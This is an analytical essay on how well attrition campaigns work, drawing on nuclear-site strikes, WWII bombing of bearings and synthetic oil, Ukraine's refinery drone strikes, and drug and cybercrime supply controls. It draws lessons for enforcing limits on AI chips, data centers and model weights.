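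The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank that studies satellite images, has reported more rebuilding since then. At Parchin, Iran is reconstructing a building called Taleghan 2 with heavier blast protection after at least two Israeli attacks since 2024, according to The Times of Israel's *Satellite images show Iran rapidly working to rebuild nuclear site*. At Minzadehei, workers cleared the rubble and repaired the hillside, and cars and trucks filled the compound again by early October, seven months after Israel bombed it, according to The Times of Israel's *Satellite photos show ‘significant’ renewed activity at Iranian nuclear site* (2026).

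The institute admits that the images don't show what work, if any, has resumed inside. The news site El Balad points out that the institute's view of Minzadehei's purpose also rests partly on Israeli military claims that nobody has independently checked. In October, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged nuclear facilities, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

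Grossi and the institute may be talking about different places, since the IAEA's list of declared nuclear facilities includes the enrichment plants but not Taleghan 2 or Minzadehei. If so, the evidence is reasonably consistent with Iran leaving its big enrichment plants in ruins, where any repair would be obvious, and working at smaller or deeper sites.

### What researchers found across many attacks

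The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps have done the main statistical work on these attacks. For *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), they collected every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities, then tested what made this more likely. Attackers mostly acted when they felt highly threatened, especially by an authoritarian state they had already fought. In an earlier version (2009), Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers.

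A second study, *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011), examined whether 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 delayed the targets' progress toward a bomb. The peacetime attacks caused a modest delay. Wartime attacks were less effective, because bombs missed or attackers didn't know where the important sites were. The most successful strikes came well before the target was close to a bomb, which is when they are hardest to justify under international law. The same problem appears in the strike models for AI, where attacks on chip factories cause the longest delays if they come before anyone has clear evidence of danger.

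Sixteen attacks is a small sample, and they are not independent. According to Fuhrmann's history, they hit only four countries without nuclear weapons: Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. Only two happened in peacetime, Israel's strikes on Osirak and al Kibar, so the conclusion about peacetime strikes rests on those two.

Attackers also choose their targets, so simply comparing countries that were attacked with countries that were not can be misleading. That comparison would make bombing look extremely effective. None of the four attacked countries has ever had a nuclear weapon, while Fuhrmann lists six countries where governments seriously considered an attack but never carried it out (Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, China and North Korea), and all six built nuclear weapons.

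Comparing programs that were attacked with those that were not is misleading because the two groups differed from the start. American officials decided that attacking China or North Korea was too risky, and India feared international condemnation if it bombed Pakistan. Israel struck Iraq and Syria when each had one main facility and neither was close to a nuclear weapon. These choices make strikes look more effective than they would be against harder targets. But attackers also choose the programs that frighten them most, whose owners may be unusually determined, and this would make strikes look less effective. With so few cases, no statistical method can fully separate these effects from the effect of the strikes themselves.

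The same two researchers applied their findings to Iran in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012). They expected an attack to achieve little because Iran had spread out its facilities, might have secret ones, and had enough experts to rebuild quickly without foreign help. They were right about the secrecy and the experts, but they seem to have been too pessimistic about the large plants, which have not reopened after seventeen months. They also thought an attack was unlikely without a history of direct war between the countries. That reason for doubting an attack weakened in 2024, when Israel and Iran began striking each other directly.

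### Delay and resolve

An attack destroys equipment, which delays the target, and changes how badly the target's leaders want the capability. Suppose a program would need ten more years at its current pace, and bombing adds three. If the attack angers the leaders into doubling their effort, and this halves the remaining thirteen years, they will finish in six and a half years, three and a half years sooner than without the attack.

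Iraq after 1981 is the best-documented example of such a reaction. Scott Silverstone, a political scientist at West Point, calls this the preventive war paradox, in which a raid succeeds militarily but leaves the attacker less secure in the long run. But Saddam's tenfold increase did not make the program ten times as fast, because managers wasted much of the money and enriching uranium was harder than they expected. We don't know when Iraq would have had a bomb if Israel had not attacked Osirak, so the raid may have sped the program up or slowed it down.

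Iran's decision to enrich to 60% looks like a similar reaction, but it was also useful for bargaining, because negotiations over the 2015 agreement were restarting that month. More bombing has not made Iran's government more flexible so far. In July 2026 American intelligence analysts judged that the strikes were unlikely to soften its negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

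Yet Iran has not, as far as anyone knows, rushed to build a bomb, although the American estimates imply that it could have finished one by the summer of 2026. It may fear that spies would notice and a third campaign would follow. If so, the strikes have had some deterrent effect. Or it may be unable to reach the stockpile, or may not want a bomb, as it has always said. Without inspections, which the strikes ended, outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right.

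A government's resolve to build nuclear weapons can also weaken for reasons that have little to do with bombing. Germany had lost interest in building one before the first raid on Vemork, and Iraq gave up its program after losing a war and most of its income.

### Which conditions for attrition held

The table applies the stock model's conditions for attrition to each case. Iraq has two columns because the campaigns before and after the Gulf War were very different.

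| Condition | Norway | Iraq after 1981 | Iraq after 1991 | Syria | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint the enforcer can close | Yes, one plant | For the reactor only | Yes, through sanctions and inspections | Yes, one site and one supplier | No, Iran makes its own centrifuges |
| Attacks or checks come faster than rebuilding | Mostly no | No, ten years passed | Yes, until inspectors left in 1998 | Not tested | At the large plants, so far |
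| Enforcer can see nearly all targets | Yes | No | Mostly | Apparently | No |
| Attacking costs less than rebuilding | Yes | Yes, for a single raid | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful, since the war disrupted world oil supplies |
| No good substitute | Graphite, which the Germans wrongly rejected | No, Iraq switched to enrichment | Yes | Apparently | The existing stockpile |
| Target gives up | Only on the plant | No | Yes | Apparently | No |

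Syria and post-1991 Iraq went longest without regaining the capability, and both met most of the conditions. Syria did so because its program was small, and Iraq because other countries had taken control of its imports and put inspectors in its buildings, which bombing alone could not have done.

Iran shows that attrition can work against large plants. It has apparently not tried to reopen Natanz or Fordow, presumably because Israel or the United States would bomb them again before the centrifuges had enriched much uranium. But losing the plants doesn't remove the stockpile or the knowledge. Grossi thought the 2025 strikes had delayed Iran considerably, but he told French radio afterward that a country with the necessary knowledge and technology can rebuild what it has lost, as CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile* reports. The Belfer Center's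 *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief on Osirak, warns that an attack may also push a program underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

### Enriched uranium, chips and weights

Model weights store the results of computation done on AI chips, so the chips are a bit like centrifuges and the weights are a bit like enriched uranium. In both cases, bombing the machines may leave behind everything they have already produced.

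Weights are much harder to eliminate than uranium, though. If attackers destroyed half of Iran's 60% stockpile, Iran would have enough for about five bombs instead of ten. Destroying half the copies of a model's weights would make no difference to anyone who still had a copy. That person could also make more copies and send them to a friendly country over the internet, which Iran can't do with uranium.

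Enriched uranium is also easier to count. Before the war, the IAEA knew Iran's stock to a tenth of a kilogram, while estimates of how many AI chips smugglers brought into China differ more than fivefold. Handling uranium leaves traces that laboratories can detect years later, and inspectors found particles at al Kibar even after Syria had bulldozed the site. AI chips leave no comparable residue. Enforcers do have one advantage with chips, which fail or become outdated within years, while uranium-235 lasts for hundreds of millions of years.

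The strongest argument for enforcement against AI is that AI hardware is harder to replace than enrichment equipment. Bombing sometimes scares off a supplier. France refused to help Iraq's nuclear program after the Osirak raid, and the West German builders of Bushehr did not return after Iraq repeatedly bombed it in the 1980s, though Russia eventually finished the plant. Iran and Iraq both learned to make enrichment equipment at home, but Iran could not make anything like an H100 chip, and even China has trouble replacing foreign memory and lithography machines. A coalition that controlled the suppliers of this hardware could keep most countries from rebuilding a large AI data center for longer than bombing has kept Iran from having centrifuges. The exceptions are the United States and China, the countries MAIM mainly concerns.

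Faster technical progress makes it easier to rebuild. Physics fixes the work needed to enrich a kilogram of uranium, and centrifuges improve slowly. Iran's IR-6 centrifuge does about six times as much work as its first model, an improvement of roughly 13% a year over around fifteen years. If the compute needed for a given AI ability falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, an AI developer would need less than a quarter as many chips after seventeen months, which is how long Iran's enrichment plants have been shut. But a six-month delay matters more in AI than in Iran's nuclear program, since it is about as long as the gap between the leading American and Chinese developers.

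Civilian use makes AI politically harder to attack and better funded than a nuclear weapons program. Iran's enrichment program cost a great deal and earned almost nothing, whereas a data center earns money from its customers, so private investors will often pay to rebuild it. Bombing a data center can also stop people from paying in shops, as the Yandex strikes did. But a civilian purpose has not always prevented attacks. Iraq bombed Bushehr while it was being built as an ordinary power station, Osirak was officially a research reactor, and Iran's drones hit Amazon's commercial sites.

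The largest difference may be that every campaign described here was against a state without nuclear weapons. American officials discussed striking Soviet nuclear sites in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union seriously considered striking China's in 1969, but neither country attacked. The only attack Fuhrmann records on a country that already had nuclear weapons was in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona plant and missed by a wide margin.

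## What does the bombing of factories, refineries and supply lines show?

Most nuclear plants that have been attacked were hit only once or a few times, usually months or years apart. A long war is a better test of attrition because an air force can hit the same factory every few weeks while the owner keeps repairing it.

### Ball bearings, 1943

In 1943, American air commanders thought they had found a chokepoint in the German arms industry. Tanks, aircraft and submarines all needed ball bearings, and about half of Germany's came from plants around one Bavarian town, Schweinfurt. The German armaments minister, Albert Speer, had already warned Hitler about this weakness in September 1942, according to World History Encyclopedia's *The Schweinfurt-Regensburg Raids*.

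The best evidence on the raids comes from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), a team that the US War Department sent into Germany to inspect bombed plants, read captured records and question officials. On August 17, 1943, 200 American bombers damaged the Schweinfurt plants so badly that September output was 35% of its earlier level. A second raid on October 14 also did severe damage, but the Americans lost 62 of their 228 bombers. They could not sustain such losses and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

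The Germans used the time to put one official in charge, give him first claim on workers and materials, and spread production over more sites. The bombs had damaged the buildings much more than the machine tools inside. Engineers redesigned equipment to use other kinds of bearings, and manufacturers drew on large stocks. More raids followed in 1944, but output was back to normal by autumn. The Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that the raids had measurably affected essential war production.

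Speer later wrote that arms production would have stopped within about four months if the Allies had kept attacking the bearing plants. He may have exaggerated, since the claim made his own recovery effort look more impressive. The other half of the industry was in other towns, so the Allies would also have had to keep plants shut in several places at once.

### Synthetic oil, 1944

Germany had little crude oil, so it made fuel from coal in large chemical plants. Thirteen of these, with some help from three newer ones, made all of its aviation gasoline. American bombers, by then escorted by long-range fighters, began attacking the plants on May 12, 1944. Fuel output fell from 316,000 tons a month before the attacks to 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September. Aviation gasoline output fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September.

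The Germans repaired these plants as energetically as they had the bearing factories, using up to 350,000 workers, but this time the bombers kept coming back. The Strategic Bombing Survey documented what happened at Leuna, the largest plant.

| Attacks on Leuna in 1944 | Production restarted | Output reached before the next heavy attack |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | After about 10 days | Partial |
| May 28 | June 3 | 75% of capacity |
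| July 7 | July 9 | 53% |
| July 20 | July 23 | 35% |
| Seven attacks, July 28 to October 7 | October 14 | 28% |

Workers at Leuna could restart the plant within days but needed weeks to restore full output, and the bombers left them less and less time between attacks. From the first attack to the end of the war, the plant's output averaged 9% of capacity. Keeping it that low took 22 attacks and 18,328 tons of bombs, one and a half times the tonnage the Allies dropped on the entire bearing industry.

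The Allies knew when to bomb the plants again because they photographed them from the air and read many coded German messages. Germany also used fuel much faster than it could now make it, and its reserves were nearly gone within six months. In early 1945, the 1,200 tanks it massed against the Soviet army at the Vistula ran out of gasoline.

The fuel shortage also kept Germany from making full use of the aircraft production it had rebuilt. Heavy raids on aircraft factories in February 1944 had not stopped production, and the air force accepted 39,807 planes that year, compared with 15,596 in 1942. But it no longer had the fuel to train enough pilots.

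The Soviet capture of the Romanian oil fields in August 1944 also contributed to the fuel shortage by removing another large source. The bombing did not end Germany's ability to recover. Fuel output rose somewhat in November and December, when bad weather made attacks less accurate, and workers were still building underground plants when Allied armies ended the war.

### Rockets underground

A few hours after the first Schweinfurt raid, nearly 600 British bombers attacked Peenemünde, the research station on the Baltic coast where German engineers were developing the V-2 ballistic missile. The bombs killed about 700 people, most of them foreign forced laborers. Historians usually estimate that the raid delayed the missile by about two months.

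Germany then moved V-2 assembly into tunnels near Nordhausen, in the Harz mountains, where concentration camp prisoners dug out the halls and built the rockets. The factory delivered its first few rockets around New Year 1944. Output stayed low and erratic until late summer, partly because the V-2 kept breaking up in flight and engineers kept changing the design. From September the factory built 600 to 700 a month, short of the planned 900.

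About 60,000 prisoners passed through the camps around the factory, and roughly a third of them died. The historian Michael Neufeld attributes at least 10,000 of these deaths to the rocket program, about twice the number of people killed in V-2 attacks. Allied bombers never stopped the tunnel factory, which American troops captured in April 1945.

Moving production underground was slow and did terrible harm, but it worked. The German government made prisoners bear most of the harm, so it was not persuaded to stop. Missiles could be assembled from parts in any large enough tunnel, but the oil industry could not move underground in time because its plants were huge connected systems of pipes and pressure vessels.

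### The Ho Chi Minh Trail

North Vietnam supplied its forces in the South through the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads, paths and river crossings in Laos and Cambodia that grew to thousands of miles. American aircraft dropped more than two million tons of bombs on Laos between 1964 and 1973, much of it on the trail. The Allies dropped about 2.7 million tons in the European theater during all of World War II.

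The forces in the South didn't need much from the trail because they got most of their food locally and could often choose when to fight. In August 1967, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told senators that these forces needed well under 100 tons of outside supplies a day. At three or four tons per truck, about thirty trucks a day would have been enough. They needed more later, when North Vietnam began sending tanks and heavy artillery.

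From late 1968, the US Air Force concentrated on destroying trucks, using sensors dropped into the jungle to find them. In the dry season of 1970–71 it claimed to have destroyed or damaged about 21,000, more than American intelligence thought North Vietnam owned. The Air Force estimated that only around a ninth of the supplies got through that season, while North Vietnam's official history reports losses of just a few percent. Both sides had reasons to exaggerate their success, but in the spring of 1972 North Vietnam attacked with more than 100,000 soldiers and hundreds of tanks, so a large volume of supplies had arrived. Some of it had come straight across the border instead of down the trail.

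The truck count misled commanders because most attacks were at night and crews often counted a truck as destroyed if they saw their shells hit it. Reconnaissance aircraft found few wrecks the next day. In 1971 the Air Force test-fired at parked trucks, found its shells less destructive than crews had assumed, and tightened the counting rules.

Even an accurate count of destroyed trucks would not have shown whether enough supplies were arriving. The Soviet Union and China could replace the trucks, and American aircraft could not attack the factories that made them. If only one ton in nine arrived, an army that needed 50 tons a day could still get them by sending 450.

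### Russia's refineries, 2024 to 2026

Ukraine's drone campaign against Russian oil refineries is the best current evidence of what happens when attacks and repairs continue side by side for years. *The Cost of Industrial Destruction* (Mikula and Sabatini, 2026) counts 22 attacks in 2024, 83 in 2025 and 32 in the first five months of 2026. In early 2024 the attacks affected about 7% of Russia's refining capacity, according to Meduza's *Ukraine’s strikes on Russian energy targets have done hundreds of millions* (2025).

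A refinery first heats crude oil in distillation units, which separate it into lighter and heavier parts. Secondary units, such as crackers and hydrocrackers, then turn these into gasoline and diesel. Russia no longer publishes detailed output figures, so the table relies on outside estimates. The figures through May 2026 come from Vakulenko's *Russian Oil Sector Battered but Not Broken by Ukrainian Air Attacks* (2026). June's figure is an International Energy Agency estimate cited in the Bulgarian news report *Удар след удар през 2026*. The last two figures are from the analytics firm Kpler, cited in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine’s strikes on refineries revert Russian oil refining to past levels*.

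| Period | Crude refined (million barrels a day) | Ukrainian attacks |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 5.3 | Before the autumn wave |
| August–September 2025 | Down to 4.8 | 26 |
| End of March 2026 | 5.2 | Campaign restarting |
| April–May 2026 | Down to 4.5 | 26 |
| June 2026 | 3.8 | Moscow refinery among those hit |
| October 2026 | 4.2 | Brief lull |
| November 2026 | 3.2 | 16 refineries targeted in four weeks |

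The first big wave of Ukrainian drone strikes on Russian refineries, in August and September 2025, did less harm than the headlines suggested. Vakulenko (2025) points out in *Have Ukrainian Drones Really Knocked Out 38% of Russia’s Oil Refining Capacity?* that the 38% loss reported by news outlets was the total capacity of every refinery that drones had attacked, so it was only an upper limit. Many plants kept running in part or reopened quickly, and the Volgograd refinery was fully back in operation 11 days after a large attack. Russia also had idle equipment, and it normally exported more than half of what it refined. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine’s Strikes Take 20% of Russia’s Oil Refining Offline* puts the fall in output at 3–6%, though Vakulenko's later estimate is 9%.

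The same number of attacks did more damage in the spring of 2026. More drones were getting through, and they were hitting equipment that is harder to replace. Light damage to a distillation unit takes a week or two to repair, but serious damage to a secondary unit takes six to eight months on average, according to *Удар след удар през 2026*.

### Strike intervals, repairs and spare parts

Kpler (2025) lists the dates of attacks on 16 refineries between August and November 2025. Ukraine hit ten of them more than once, and the median gap between attacks on the same refinery was 26 days. At that pace, a distillation unit that took 11 days to repair, like Volgograd's, would run for more than half of the time between attacks, but a hydrocracker that took six months to repair would never restart. The pace was similar in 2026. Prensa Libre's *Cómo Ucrania ataca con drones los puntos más vulnerables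 de las refinerías*, a translated Washington Post analysis, found that drones hit at least two-thirds of the 36 major refineries between April and August, some of them five times.

Western sanctions slow the repairs. The European Union banned exports of refining equipment to Russia soon after the 2022 invasion, according to Xataka's *Ucrania está paralizando las refinerías rusas*. Specialized hydrocracker parts have to be ordered, and RFE/RL's *Hydrocracker Strikes Spark Fuel Crunch As Ukraine Pounds Russian Refineries* reports that sanctions have lengthened waits that were already weeks or months. Russian companies find substitutes at home or in China, so the sanctions seem to work mainly by delaying each repair long enough for drones to strike again before it is finished.

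Damage may also build up. Repeated emergency shutdowns heat and cool the equipment, which weakens its metal, and Vakulenko does not know how close the most-attacked plants are to breaking. Mikula and Sabatini found that after a refinery's first hit, the night lights just outside it dimmed by about 30% and did not recover within a year, while there was no comparable decline around other targets. Night lights are an indirect measure of activity, and the result includes the effects of later attacks on the same refinery.

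The clearest sign of how much the pace of attacks matters came in October, when Russian companies made repairs during a lull in the strikes. By the end of the month, refineries were processing about 5 million barrels a day, according to industry sources in Arab News' *Recent Ukrainian attacks have reduced Russia’s oil processing capacity by 30 percent*. That was nearly the March level, before the worst damage. Ukraine then resumed its attacks, and by mid-November refining had fallen by 45%, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone attacks have cut the amount of oil Russia refines* (2026). Kpler's average refining figure for November is the lowest since the late 1990s.

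The campaign's doubters were therefore partly right. In mid-2026, bne IntelliNews' *How effective are Ukraine’s drone strikes at destroying Russian refinery production?* argued that production recovers quickly. Production recovered quickly again in October, when Ukraine allowed it to.

Russia made 2.5 million tons of gasoline in November and normally needs up to 3.1 million, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ukrainian drone attacks slash Russian petrol production by 24%* (2026). Imports of up to half a million tons covered much of the gap, and some filling stations are rationing sales. The Insider's *De-crudeification* estimates that the army needs only about 2–5% of the country's gasoline, diesel and jet fuel. As of July, there was no confirmation that the attacks had limited the army in battle. Ukraine has created a serious shortage for civilians, but to leave the army short of fuel too, it would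 have to destroy nearly all refining and block imports, because the government would supply soldiers first.

Putin has proposed building many small refineries, which would be harder to knock out. Building them would take years and cost hundreds of billions of rubles. Ukraine has to keep making drones. Vakulenko reported in June that one company was building about 100 long-range drones a day and that around 10% of them reached their targets.

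### What made attacks work

Having few targets helps an attacker but isn't enough. The ball-bearing plants at Schweinfurt were a narrower target than the oil industry, but the Allies failed there because they didn't return for four months. The Leuna oil plant also recovered quickly after every early attack, and its output stayed down only because the bombers returned quickly. The Ho Chi Minh Trail had so many routes and was so simple to repair that bombing didn't close it at any pace.

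The larger the target's stocks, the longer an attacker has to keep bombing before a shortage appears. German manufacturers could use stored bearings until the bearing factories recovered. But engines burn fuel, so Germany needed new supplies of it every day. Russia's fuel exports worked like a stock in 2025, because it could keep fuel at home that it would otherwise have sold abroad. By the summer of 2026 it had banned most of those exports, so further losses directly affected Russian drivers.

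Attackers also need to know what is still running, which is difficult even with good satellites. The Irish Times' *How Vladimir Putin’s refinery dream became a target for Ukraine* (2026) cites a German company's thermal images in describing the Kstovo refinery as offline since May. Meduza's *What really happens after Ukraine strikes a Russian oil refinery?* (2026) used images from the same company and found that only one of the plant's five distillation units had stopped. Industry sources had reported damage to a second unit, but it was still hot. A cracking unit that nobody had reported as damaged had gone cold. An attacker who believed the first account might have left Kstovo alone while it kept making fuel.

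### Oil plants and trails in AI

Advanced chip factories are the AI targets most like synthetic oil plants. They are few, large and intricate, and nobody could quickly split one up or move it into a tunnel. They also take years to replace, so an attacker would not need to bomb them again every few weeks. But chips last for years, while fuel can be burned only once. Germany ran out of oil in six months, whereas a country that lost its chip supply would still have most of its chips after five years. Bombing the factories would therefore stop a country from keeping up with its rivals' growth long before it removed the country's existing capabilities.

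Large data centers are as visible as refineries, and their transformers and turbines, like hydrocrackers, can take two years or more to replace. But the chips are more like Schweinfurt's machine tools, which often survived when the roof fell in. Yandex says it moved its supercomputers out of damaged buildings within weeks. A government could also put data centers underground, as Germany did with V-2 production, but they would still need a lot of power and cooling, which an attacker could look for.

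Smuggled chips, rented computing time and copied weights are more like the Ho Chi Minh Trail. There are many routes, and a small actor needs only a little to get through. Enforcers can easily repeat the mistake of counting destroyed trucks by reporting how many chips they have seized or how many accounts they have closed. Those numbers can rise every year while the target still gets everything it needs. The better measure is how much computing power the target has running and what its models can do.

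As training methods improve, AI training becomes less like the oil industry as a target and more like the trail. If the computing power needed to train a given model keeps halving every eight months, a model that takes 100,000 chips today will need only about 4,400 in three years, or about 550 servers. The Indian company that sent AI servers to Russia in 2024 reportedly shipped twice that many servers in five months.

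## What do campaigns against drugs and online crime show?

In a bombing campaign, the attacker faces one government that decides what to repair, whereas an illegal market consists of many small suppliers who want money and have no common leader. When the police arrest one supplier, the others gain customers. Chip smugglers and people who repost deleted AI models work in much the same way. Police have fought drug suppliers for decades and online criminals for about half as long, and researchers have measured how quickly both kinds of market recover.

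### Crops and shipments

The police often target the drug itself by destroying crops or seizing shipments. Jonathan Caulkins, who studies drug policy at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks a big seizure doesn't hurt traffickers much because they can usually replace the shipment, according to the Inter-American Dialogue (2026). Cocaine is cheap to make, and most of what users pay covers the cost and danger of getting it to them.

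Colombia spent about two decades spraying weedkiller from the air on coca, the plant used to make cocaine. In 2006 it promised Ecuador not to spray within 10 kilometers of their shared border. *On the Effects of Enforcement on Illegal Markets* (Mejía, Restrepo and Rozo, 2017) uses this promise as a natural experiment. Land just inside the 10-kilometer line is much like land just outside it, so a sudden change in the amount of coca at the line should show the effect of spraying. Each additional hectare sprayed reduced the crop by only 0.022 to 0.03 hectares, so the government had to spray 33 to 45 hectares to eliminate one hectare of coca. Farmers could replant, or cut the bushes back and let them regrow. Even this estimate may overstate the effect of spraying, because if some farmers moved their coca into the protected strip, the comparison would count it as eliminated when it had only moved.

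Coca growing can also move between countries. From 1995 to 1999, the area planted with coca fell from about 115,000 hectares to 39,000 in Peru and from 49,000 to 22,000 in Bolivia, according to United Nations figures. In Colombia it rose from 51,000 to 160,000, so the total for the three countries went up slightly.

After 2006 Colombia put more effort into seizing finished cocaine, which reduced supply. The Cato Institute's *Scarcity without Leviathan* reports that the supply of Colombian cocaine fell by 62%, from 522 metric tons to 200 by 2009. In the United States, the price of a pure gram in small purchases rose by only 37%, from about $135 to $185, perhaps because Peru and Bolivia also produce cocaine and dealers had stocks.

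The shortage also affected Mexico, where cartels move Colombian cocaine to the American border. In *Scarcity without Leviathan*, Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo (2020) compared monthly cocaine seizures in Colombia with monthly violence in Mexico. The amount Colombian police seize in a given month probably has little to do with what Mexican gangs are doing, so the comparison is a fairly good test of whether scarcity causes violence. Violence rose when cocaine was scarcer, especially near the United States and in places with several cartels. Castillo and colleagues calculate that the decline in Colombian supply could explain 10% to 14% of the increase in Mexican violence between 2006 and 2009.

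They think this happened because scarcity raised prices and gave the cartels more to fight over. Drug users cut back only a little when prices rise. If a 10% cut in supply raises the price by 20%, dealers as a group take in 8% more money. Castillo and Kronick (2020) similarly argue in *The Logic of Violence in Drug War* that seizures can increase traffickers' profits. Higher profits also attract new suppliers, so a market can recover even if every smuggler the police catch stays in prison.

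### Cutting off an ingredient

In the 1990s, methamphetamine producers depended on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, cold-medicine ingredients made by a small number of factories. A few American companies were selling tons of them to illegal laboratories. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) seized more than 25 metric tons from three of these companies between May and December 1995, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

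*The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) measured the effects of the shortage of methamphetamine ingredients, using DEA records of price and purity and hospital, treatment and arrest records from California. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions linked to the drug fell by half, and its use among people under arrest fell by 55%. Admissions for heroin and cocaine hardly changed, which suggests that the shortage was responsible. But the price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests had nearly recovered within 18 months. Producers had apparently found other ingredients or other suppliers.

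Congress then tightened the rules on these ingredients in 1996 and 1997. The 1996 rules had no measurable effect on hospital admissions, possibly because they covered products that large producers didn't use much. After the 1997 rules, methamphetamine admissions fell by 25% to 77% in three western states, and eight years later they were still below their earlier level.

*Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) reviews all the usable research on controls on the chemicals used to make illegal drugs. It covers 26 studies of 37 controls, mostly American ones on methamphetamine. Fourteen of the controls worked, for periods ranging from some months to seven years. The other 23 failed because they covered chemicals that producers weren't using, targeted small operations, or left suppliers able to switch to new sources or routes. In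 about a quarter of the studies, other events at the same time may have affected the results.

Cocaine prices illustrate this problem. One study in the review found that American cocaine prices doubled after the United States placed restrictions in 2006 on sodium permanganate, which is used to refine cocaine. Castillo and colleagues attribute higher prices in the same years to Colombia's seizures. Both may have contributed, in which case each study overstates the effect of the cause it examined.

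Limits on cold-medicine sales in American pharmacies moved methamphetamine production abroad. *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2014) estimates that state limits cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36% but finds no change in consumption. Another study that Giommoni and colleagues reviewed estimates that the limits raised American producers' costs by 114% to 190%. In the areas nearest the Mexican border, imports grew from about 60% of the market to between 75% and 85%. Without this switch to imports, prices would have risen roughly three to six times as much.

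Mexico banned pseudoephedrine in 2008, and its methamphetamine producers switched to a recipe based on phenyl-2-propanone, which they can make from many common substances. Controlling an ingredient therefore worked well only while producers had no other recipe.

### The fall in American overdose deaths

The United States may recently have had a shortage like the one in 1995, but much larger. Annual overdose deaths peaked at 112,418 in August 2023 and fell to an estimated 66,937 in the twelve months to April 2026, according to *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026). Most of these deaths involved fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid that Mexican traffickers make largely from Chinese chemicals.

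Kasey Vangelov, Peter Reuter and colleagues argue in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (2026) that producers ran short of the chemicals used to make fentanyl, possibly because the Chinese government restricted them. The purity of fentanyl powder fell from about 25% in 2023 to 11% by the end of 2024, and more drug users on Reddit complained of a shortage. Deaths also fell in Canada, which had very different drug policies, according to Driscoll's *Study* (2026). China's role is the weakest part of the argument, because little is known about what its government did. Reuter told reporters only that "we thought we could make a case" (Fortune, *Overdose deaths in U.S. have been dropping for over 2 years*, 2026).

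*Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* (Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues, 2026) tested the argument region by region. If purity drives deaths, deaths should have risen when purity doubled between July 2022 and September 2023. They rose by 9% in the West but fell by 15% in the South, 20% in the Northeast and 45% in the Midwest. Over the following year, purity and deaths fell together everywhere, but many unrelated things were also returning to normal after the pandemic. Over the whole period, before correction for shared trends, consumer price inflation tracked overdose deaths more closely than fentanyl purity did.

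This test casts more doubt on the purity data than on a shortage. In 2023 the DEA concentrated on testing large wholesale seizures, which are usually purer, so the apparent doubling in purity may partly reflect a change in what it tested. If so, it isn't surprising that deaths didn't track the purity data. In the second year, deaths fell by 44% to 49% in all four regions. A national shortage could explain such a uniform decline, but so could other nationwide changes.

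Such changes included easier access to naloxone, which reverses overdoses, and to addiction treatment. Fewer young people were starting to use opioids, and many existing users had died. In *Proportion of Fentanyl Reports in Illicit Drug Seizures and Opioid Mortality*, Dahlen, Lei and colleagues (2026) found that the share of drug seizures containing fentanyl fell, but that this was associated with only 9.2% of the fall in deaths. Their measure ignores the fentanyl's strength, so it would miss most of a shortage's effect if dealers were diluting the drug. A shortage probably contributed to the fall in deaths, but nobody has shown how much.

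The newest data suggest that any shortage has ended in the West. *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations in Urine* (Tanz, Whitley and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, used urine tests from people in addiction treatment. In the West, fentanyl concentrations fell by 59% between early 2023 and the summer of 2024, then rose by 268% over the next two years, to about 50% above where they started. In the same region, powder was replacing counterfeit pills, which usually contain less fentanyl. In the other three regions, concentrations this summer were still 34% to 65% below their early 2023 level.

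Chemists are also inventing substitutes for fentanyl. A federally funded laboratory in Pennsylvania identified 27 new drugs in all of 2025 and 23 in less than five months of 2026, according to CBS News' *Overdose deaths fall for 3rd straight year amid a changing drug supply* (2026). One of them, cychlorphine, may be up to ten times as strong as fentanyl. Brookings (2024) warns that synthetic drugs are harder to suppress than plant-based ones because producers can choose from many starting chemicals.

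Some drug shortages do last. Heroin became scarce in Australia around the start of 2001. Opioid deaths there fell from 1,116 in 1999 to 386 in 2001 and stayed well below their peak for more than a decade. The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War* credits the country's unusual geography, which let police cut supply far more than the United States ever has. Some researchers think Asian traffickers also chose to switch to other drugs.

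### Takedowns online

The police can seize an entire online business in one morning. The best-studied examples are booters, websites that let anyone knock a victim offline by flooding their internet connection with traffic. A month of attacks costs about $20, according to *Evidence based policing (of booters)*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of security researchers at Cambridge.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) counted attacks over five years using decoy servers that looked like the machines booters misuse. Arrests reduced attacks for only about two weeks, and prison sentences had no widespread effect, according to Glasgow City of Science and Innovation. Broader measures worked for longer. Attacks stayed lower for 13 weeks after Hack Forums, a website where booters found many of their customers, closed its booter section in 2016.

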